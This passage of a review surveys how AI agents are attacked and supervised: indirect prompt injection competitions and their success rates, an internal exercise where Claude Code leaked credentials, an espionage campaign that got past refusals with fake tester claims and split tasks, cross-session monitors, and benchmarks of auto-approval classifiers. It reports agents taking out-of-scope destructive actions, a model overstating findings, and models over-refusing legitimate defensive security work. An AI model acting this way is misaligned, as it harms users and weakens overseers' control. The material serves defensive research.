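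Zhu and colleagues instead favour a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state just as the outside text arrives. On Qwen3-14B, the probe caught 97% of hijacked runs and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones. But the test runs used the same four types of injection as the training runs, and no attacker tried to fool the probe, so it has not yet met Nasr and colleagues' standard for testing defences.

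### 272,000 attempts on thirteen models

The second large experiment tested models instead of defences. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

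The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a screen. A participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. The organisers chose actions close to the agent's job. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

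In nearly all the scenarios, the attack also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the injection or the harmful action. In the deadline scenario, for example, the assistant had to deliver a normal-looking summary that left the message out. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because users mostly read only the final reply, and few will work through the full record of tool calls, though it may be available. In most scenarios a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place, and a language model scored the reply for concealment.

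Requiring concealment lowers the headline rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the test for concealment. For Opus 4.5 the share was 24%, so its 0.5% headline rate corresponds to a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Concealment matters much more when the user could still undo the damage, as with the deadline message, than when the agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger, because the user can't get the file back even after finding out.

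Counting scenarios instead of attempts gives a different result. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the comparison. They beat Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, at least once in 13 of them, or more than a third.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the thirteen models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a hard science test was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. The developer mattered more, which suggests that resistance depends on how a company trains its models. Anthropic, whose model did best, had proposed the competition, but participants saw the models under random names and could not tell which company's model they were attacking.

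### Attacks that carry over

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, much as Korgul and colleagues found for attacks that worked on GPT-5. But none of the attacks that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

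Some attacks also worked across tasks. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts, changing only a few words to suit each task, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each gave the agent a false account of the setting it was working in. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness lies in how models in general learn to follow instructions, and they call for limits in the surrounding system as well as better training.

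### What the competition leaves open

Participants had more information than most real attackers would. They saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers also had vendors switch off any filters that normally sit in front of their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

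That is fair about the attackers' information, but not their skill. Anyone could enter, and the success rates average over all participants, though a small number of them produced a disproportionate share of the successes. A skilled attacker would therefore do better than the average. Participants also could not follow up within a conversation, as a real correspondent could.

Other limits make the exact figures uncertain without clearly pushing them up or down. People spread their effort unevenly across models and scenarios. Most models ran with their reasoning mode off, and in the one direct comparison, reasoning made Kimi K2 somewhat more resistant. Each attempt ran only once, and the same text often failed when the organisers tried it again on the same model, so a recorded success shows only that an attack can work.

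### What repeated attempts add up to

For *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*,

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

At the competition's lowest rate, *p* = 0.5%, the formula gives a 39% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds. At 0.1%, roughly the single-attempt rate Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.7, the formula gives 9.5%, whereas Anthropic measured 5–6%.

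Rounding alone might explain that gap, since a true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give 5.4%. The evidence from other models is clearer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

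| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |

The formula overshoots because the attempts are not independent. A benchmark's single-attempt rate is an average over scenarios, some of which are much easier to attack than others. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average rate is 0.1%. After a hundred attempts at each, the chance of a successful attack is 63% in the vulnerable scenario and still zero in the others, so the average is 6.3%, not the 9.5% the formula gives. Attempts that share an idea also tend to fail together, because a model that rejects one version will probably reject the next.

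Learning has the opposite effect, since an attacker's fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so with *p* = 0 the formula predicts that repeating the attack will never succeed. But the search program changed the attack and succeeded in three out of four scenarios. Developers therefore have to measure both the single-attempt success rate and the rate after a hundred attempts, because the first doesn't determine the second.

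The expected number of successes is easier to calculate because the attempts do not have to be independent. If 10,000 malicious emails reach assistants like the one in the example, and each has a 0.1% chance of working, the expected number of successes is ten. Dependence between the attempts affects only whether those successes are spread across ten companies or concentrated in one.

### How far models have improved

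Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's system cards give the clearest series. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and Anthropic published its figures for Opus 4.7 in May 2026. If the two Gray Swan tests are comparable, an attacker who tries once became nearly fifty times less likely to succeed over that half-year, but one who makes a hundred attempts became only about eleven times less likely to succeed.

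The improvement continued over the summer. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from the July 2026 system card. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of what such an agent encounters, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% could still plausibly have produced no successes.

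The kind of work an agent does can matter as much as the model. Attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate at the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show a similar difference. The model resists direct injection very well, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher success rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content.

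Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, September 1, 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. In a separate behavioural audit, however, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 had.

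## When a trusted user passes on or disguises the harmful request

Unverified claims of authority are especially dangerous in the user's message, because models and harnesses trust that message more than anything the agent reads while it works. An attacker can trick an honest user into passing on a harmful request, or can act as the user and deceive the model directly. Anthropic has published a case of each kind, and the two kinds need different remedies.

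### An employee passes on a task

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic played the attacker in an internal exercise. The researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run a task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of the task read like routine set-up work, but it also had the agent send login credentials from the employee's computer to an outside server. The employee ran it. In 25 repeat runs of the same text, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

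That figure describes a single text that had already persuaded an employee to paste it. The exercise shows that the model provided almost no protection once the text was pasted. Anthropic doesn't say how many employees the researcher approached, so we can't tell from the exercise how easily staff fall for such requests.

Many defences against injection, including MELON, look for actions that don't stem from the user's request. Here the user's request was the attack, so there was no mismatch to find.

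Anthropic says that its model-level safeguards are based on the user's intent, and that a classifier has nothing anomalous to catch when the user types the instruction. It also says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A careful contractor might not have, since sending credentials to an unfamiliar server is odd no matter who asks. A check on the action itself would have had something anomalous to detect, though it could still have missed it.

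Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment work in this situation, namely keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing transfer. Neither limit depends on knowing who wrote the task.

After the exercise, staff shared the working text in the company's Slack, and somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The direct injection could now also become an indirect one, so the team added a marker to the thread that would show if an agent picked it up.

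### Operators who claimed to be testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations.

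Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split the operation into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and Claude carried these out without access to the wider purpose. The software tracked progress and combined the results.

Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained, but some intrusions had already succeeded. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping ways to detect such attacks earlier.

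Claude's errors hindered the operators more than its refusals did. It overstated findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it didn't hold other attackers back for long. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the campaign's operating model had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, including lone individuals. Some of these attackers' agents ran for hours or days with minimal supervision.

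Security specialists criticised the 2025 report. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one, djnn, who objected that little of it could be verified. The report lacked the usual technical traces, such as domain names and file fingerprints, that other organisations could look for on their own networks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts also questioned how autonomous the operation had been.

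The complaint about evidence is fair, because the 80–90% figure is Anthropic's estimate from its own records and outsiders can't check it. LeCun's objection concerns motive, and Meta had its own stake in open models. But other researchers have since supported the account of how the operators deceived Claude, with experiments showing that dividing a task gets it past checks. The September 2026 report also includes technical traces for several of its cases.

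### Whose limits apply

The deceived employee was on the defender's side and would have stopped the task if they had understood its effect. The company could also restrict what the agent could access on that employee's computer.

A dishonest user can approve every permission prompt, switch off the sandbox and connect the agent to any tool. The espionage group built its own framework around Claude, mostly from freely available security tools. The model's provider could then control only what the model agreed to do, who had an account and which patterns of use led to a ban.

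### How dividing a task hides its purpose

Suppose a company requires a second signature on any purchase above $10,000, and a buyer splits a $45,000 order into five invoices of $9,000. Each invoice passes without one. The problem appears only when somebody adds the invoices up, so reading each one more carefully wouldn't help.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) likewise defines a divided attack as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, although no single request does. If honest people make the same requests, a check that evaluates them one at a time can stop the attack only by also blocking honest work, which is Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's trade-off.

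*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested this with 253 harmful tasks, each divided into six subtasks on average. Three filters judged each subtask without seeing the other subtasks or the overall task, and labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of them benign. At that rate, a filter would flag at least one of six subtasks in about 17% of attacks if its judgements were independent. The filters may have been right about the individual subtasks, which the researchers had designed to be harmless in isolation.

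### Honest people make the same requests

Defenders have to study malicious software, test for weaknesses and trace intrusions, so a provider that refused anything resembling an attack would block their work too. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* acknowledges that many practitioners do legitimate work that overlaps with what its safeguards block.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse legitimate requests from defenders. They collected 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker can use them.

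Stating a legitimate purpose didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues also reworded refused prompts to leave it out. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could have come from asking again, since a model's answers vary. The three models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date.

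The same kind of claim that helped the espionage group may therefore have hurt the students. How much a claim should count depends on who tends to make it:

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{dishonest}\mid\text{claim})}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{dishonest})}.$$

If honest and dishonest users are equally likely to claim authorisation, the last fraction is 1 and the claim provides no information. If dishonest users claim it more often, the claim is a reason for suspicion. Anyone can type the claim, so a provider that wants useful evidence has to ask for something harder to fake.

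### Verified identity

OpenAI and Anthropic now relax some safeguards for security professionals who prove their identity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later gained more tiers. The current version, Daybreak, covers only systems that users own or have explicit permission to test. Only organisations can apply for the higher tier, Daybreak Red.

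Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals with a government photo ID can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work. The second tier, for authorised penetration testing, is open only to organisations and allows up to 75 users. An in-house team must show evidence such as professional certifications, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The third tier covers tests of critical infrastructure, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

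Honest users bear most of the cost:

- Anthropic aims to decide within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the second, where high demand was causing longer waits. A team already under attack can't wait that long, so it has to apply beforehand.
- Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data.
- OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key, and doesn't offer the programme in every region. It also removed some users' access because of an error in its own verification process, and they had to reapply.
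- Both companies warn that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked.

Neither programme's documentation gives figures for how much misuse verification prevents. Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how attackers can get around identity checks. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that let software use a customer's account, so the activity appeared under the owners' names. Other attackers tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One criminal claimed to have collected rewards for reporting security flaws from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. Genuine research credentials would not have shown that this person was honest.

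Shorter-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. In another case in the report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. The verification programme requires participants to replace keys at least every seven days. This would have cut the criminals' access to a week at most, unless they could also steal the replacement.

Identity verification doesn't protect a deceived employee, because the employee's identity is genuine. It can increase the damage, because an attacker's task runs under relaxed safeguards when a verified tester pastes it in. OpenAI reduces this risk in the Codex app by leaving the relaxed mode off until the user turns it on.

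### Monitoring more than one request

A monitor can look for a harmful purpose split across one conversation, one user's sessions or many accounts. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on a benchmark of about 6,200 conversations. Monitors that judged the agent's actions rated a randomly chosen split attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless conversation about 95% of the time. For injections that arrived through tools, the figure was 99%, compared with 52%, close to guessing, for monitors that judged the conversation's content. This supports checking actions in cases like the February exercise, although the benchmark's injections didn't come through the user.

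Timing was a bigger problem. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as timely only if it came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attacker's goal was complete. Earlier warnings interrupt work that still looks innocent, and stolen data can't be recovered afterward. Every monitor did poorly on divided attacks by this standard.

An attacker can also start a new session for each task. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes tracking what a user has obtained rather than the user's stated purpose. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires. A model checks the assistant's output in every session for those components, and the system adds any it finds to a running list for that user. When the user's list includes enough of the components for one attack, the system flags the user. Repeated or irrelevant sessions don't remove anything from the list.

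Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 168) | False alarms (of 168) |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages judged together | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Magnet caught only five more attacks than the simpler method, so most of the gain came simply from looking across sessions. The attacks covered just two kinds of harm, and the attackers didn't adapt or spread their work over several accounts. Magnet also can't detect an attack unless an expert has broken it down in advance.

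Magnet raised six false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios, but attackers are rare among real users, so most of the people it flags could be honest. If 100 of 100,000 users were attackers and the same rates held, Magnet would flag 75 attackers and nearly 3,600 honest people. The false alarm rate could be lower in practice, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attack attempts. It could be higher among security professionals, since a penetration tester may legitimately gather the same components as an attacker. A provider would then need to verify the user's identity to interpret the warning.

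Catching attackers who use several accounts requires monitoring across accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group similar requests from different accounts and have a language model review a group once enough suspicion builds up. In simulated traffic with a hundred times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, their monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns while blocking 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that blocked the same share of harmless conversations caught 55%. Their monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

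The advantage was larger when harmless traffic was only ten times as common, and a real provider's ratio may be far above a hundred. Brown and colleagues say their method helps but does not solve the problem, because a determined attacker can disguise the connection between tasks. The method also requires the provider to compare conversations from unrelated customers, which reduces privacy for all of them.

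### Limits on tools

Limits on file access and outgoing traffic are the best defense against the attack in the February exercise. They are inconvenient, because some legitimate tasks need credentials or a new network destination, and someone has to grant that access deliberately.

These limits would have done little against the espionage group, which controlled its own tools. The limits that mattered in that case were those at the roughly 30 organisations it targeted. Anthropic reports that the later attacks it investigated also relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices. Fixing those weaknesses protects a target regardless of what the attacker tells the model.

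Tool limits also matter for verified professionals, who are attractive targets for deception because the safeguards on their use are relaxed. Organisations applying for Anthropic's two higher tiers must attest that they control outgoing network traffic and the devices their testers use. But the attestation is the organisation's own statement, and it protects testers only if the controls are in place.

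## Approval prompts and the classifiers that replace them

Fixed limits can't settle every case, because coding agents often propose actions that are harmless in one project and destructive in another. Deleting a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) may be routine tidying, or it may destroy a colleague's unfinished work. Somebody has to judge each one, and early coding agents left this to the user.

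Claude Code at first let the model read files freely but asked the user for approval before the model changed a file, ran a shell command or opened a network connection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. During 2026 Anthropic handed most of these decisions to a classifier. Whether that made Claude Code safer depends on how carefully users read the prompts and how often the classifier is wrong.

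### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people have to approve many requests in a row. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of Claude Code's launch. A 93% approval rate isn't proof of fatigue, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a perfectly attentive user will still approve the other 99.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is therefore only part of the problem, since most testers approved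 the command even early in a session.

Research from before AI agents, summarised in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), found that few users pay attention to the permission screen when they install an app, and that they accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Agents' requests are harder to judge because the action itself may not contain the information the user needs. A prompt to run a set-up script, for example, shows the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

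Being careful in general doesn't seem to help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and also face more prompts, and probably not because knowing about the risks makes people careless.

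People who tire of prompts also find ways to avoid them, so for many users the alternative to a classifier is no check at all. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had also allowed every command beginning with "python".

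### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code data to measure how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

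Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise the agent. A beginner who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, because the agent is already waiting for permission. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and another 17% of interruptions were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures may also partly reflect who keeps using the product, since people who distrust agents are less likely to reach their 750th session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

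An interruption also has to come in time. A user who is watching can stop a long rewrite halfway through, but not a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. Watching becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the replacement of approval prompts with a classifier in March 2026, as a research preview. Auto mode became the default on the individual and team plans in August, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in it on every plan. OpenAI and the coding tool Cursor introduced similar systems, both called Auto-review. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, justifies Cursor's version with the same argument Anthropic makes, that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of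 them.

Auto mode sorts each proposed action into one of three tiers:

1. Actions that only read or search run immediately, as do any that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one covering all Python programs.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run immediately. Anthropic reasons that users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
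3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage produces a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second stage runs only if the first flags the action, and it reasons through the same input before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

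The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results so that instructions on an untrusted web page can't reach it. When Anthropic included the commentary and tool results, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went too far. Given only the tool calls, it caught the most such actions but also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

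This design gives the classifier less context. If the agent proposes cancelling a particular job on a shared computer cluster, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

### Miss rate and false-block rate

A checker's miss rate is the share of the actions it should stop that it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of the actions it should allow that it stops. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

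| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the number of overeager actions the classifier misses. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, and a true rate from about 9% to 30% would be consistent with that result. These actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed.

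In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

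Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are risky. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier blocks 83 of the risky actions and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,900 harmless actions, or about 40, so roughly two-thirds of its blocks are correct. After a wrong block, the agent usually needs only one retry, but a missed action could destroy a production database. The share of correct blocks falls when risky actions are rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 were risky, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and still block about 40 harmless ones.

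### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode in April 2026 and found a miss rate of 81%. At that rate, 81 of the 100 risky actions in the example would pass.

AmPermBench has 128 maintenance tasks in which an agent deletes old branches, cancels jobs, restarts services or clears out stored files. The user is honest but often vague. For example, a request might say that "my stale job for ticket 4812" could use attention, on a cluster where similar jobs belong to other people. The benchmark fixes in advance which targets the agent may change in each task. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 state-changing actions.

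| Actions | Out-of-scope actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 that it never examined | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The classifier never examined 36.8% of the actions because they were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows in its second tier. In this test, the folder held the files that recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the record instead, which had the same effect, though it wasn't trying to evade the check. Auto mode's designers had assumed that dangerous changes go through the shell, but that isn't true when a file in the project controls a running system. Reviewing an edit later does little good if the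 system has already acted on it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested a version from the autumn, notes that permitted file operations in the working folder still skip the classifier.

The classifier also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did examine, so closing this gap would not have been enough. It also blocked nearly a third of the authorised actions. If the overall false-block rate of 19.8% applied to the example, auto mode would block about 1,960 harmless actions instead of 40, and sessions would keep falling back to manual approval.

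Ji and colleagues say their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, while AmPermBench deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The share of actions that skipped the classifier also depends on how the researchers built the simulated systems. But vague requests do cause real accidents. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction.

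The benchmark also shows that auto mode helped little with tasks like these. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. The rate rose only for tasks that involved restarting services, from 43.8% to 59.4%, and fell slightly for those that involved clearing out stored files.

### Three products on the same tasks

For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached each product's checker.

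| Product | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% (19 of 52) |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% (12 of 116) |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% (15 of 49) |

The table can't be used to rank the checkers, because each one judged a different agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed 24 out-of-scope actions and Codex's proposed 84, and the two sets may also have differed in difficulty. The products also send different kinds of action to their checkers. A fairer measure of the whole product is how many of the 128 tasks ended with an out-of-scope change, which was 13 for Claude Code, 24 for Qwen Code and 54 for Codex. Much of Claude Code's lead came from its agent proposing fewer out-of-scope actions.

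The figures also don't show that Claude Code's classifier had improved since April. The right comparison is with the 70.3% miss rate for examined actions, and a sample of 24 is too small to distinguish 54% from that. The classifier's answers also varied between runs. When Yang and colleagues had it judge the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 and then 16.

More worryingly, the checkers barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorised ones. Codex blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorised ones, and Qwen Code blocked 20% and 31%. Only Claude Code blocked a larger share of out-of-scope actions, at 46% against 37%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and a checker that blocked actions at random would have done about as well on these tasks.

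Auto-review did much better in OpenAI's own evaluation. Trębacz and colleagues reported that, running on an earlier model, it denied 90.3% of artificial overeager cases. Those cases covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, which a checker can often recognise from the action alone. In AmPermBench, the forbidden and permitted actions usually use the same command on different targets.

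Stronger models didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave the recorded actions to a more capable model from each vendor, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code's false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

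### Stating the authorised scope

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the checkers lacked the rule that the agent broke, which appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. One user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only that user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved the action. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof applies here even without an attacker, because no checker can separate two cases that look identical to it. The high miss rates therefore reflect missing instructions at least as much as poor judgement.

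Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request that specified which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
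| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell, whereas making a checker stricter normally lowers one and raises the other. For Codex, though, the drop in false blocks narrowly missed statistical significance.

One of the two design errors behind many of the remaining misses is letting low risk make up for poor authorisation. Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run it approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly because the damage seemed small or reversible. The fix is to block any action the user hasn't authorised, even if the risk is low.

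The other error is leaving out tool results. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in an earlier tool result that the checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read. Yang and colleagues tested nine models using the same procedure. Stating the scope cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results cut it to 2%. Tool results didn't help without a stated scope.

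Anthropic withholds tool results from the classifier because they may contain an attacker's text. Including them would improve accuracy but weaken the defence against injection. A harness can avoid some of this trade-off by looking up specific facts itself. Claude Code now does this in one case, giving the classifier the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

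Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the scope stated, and no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

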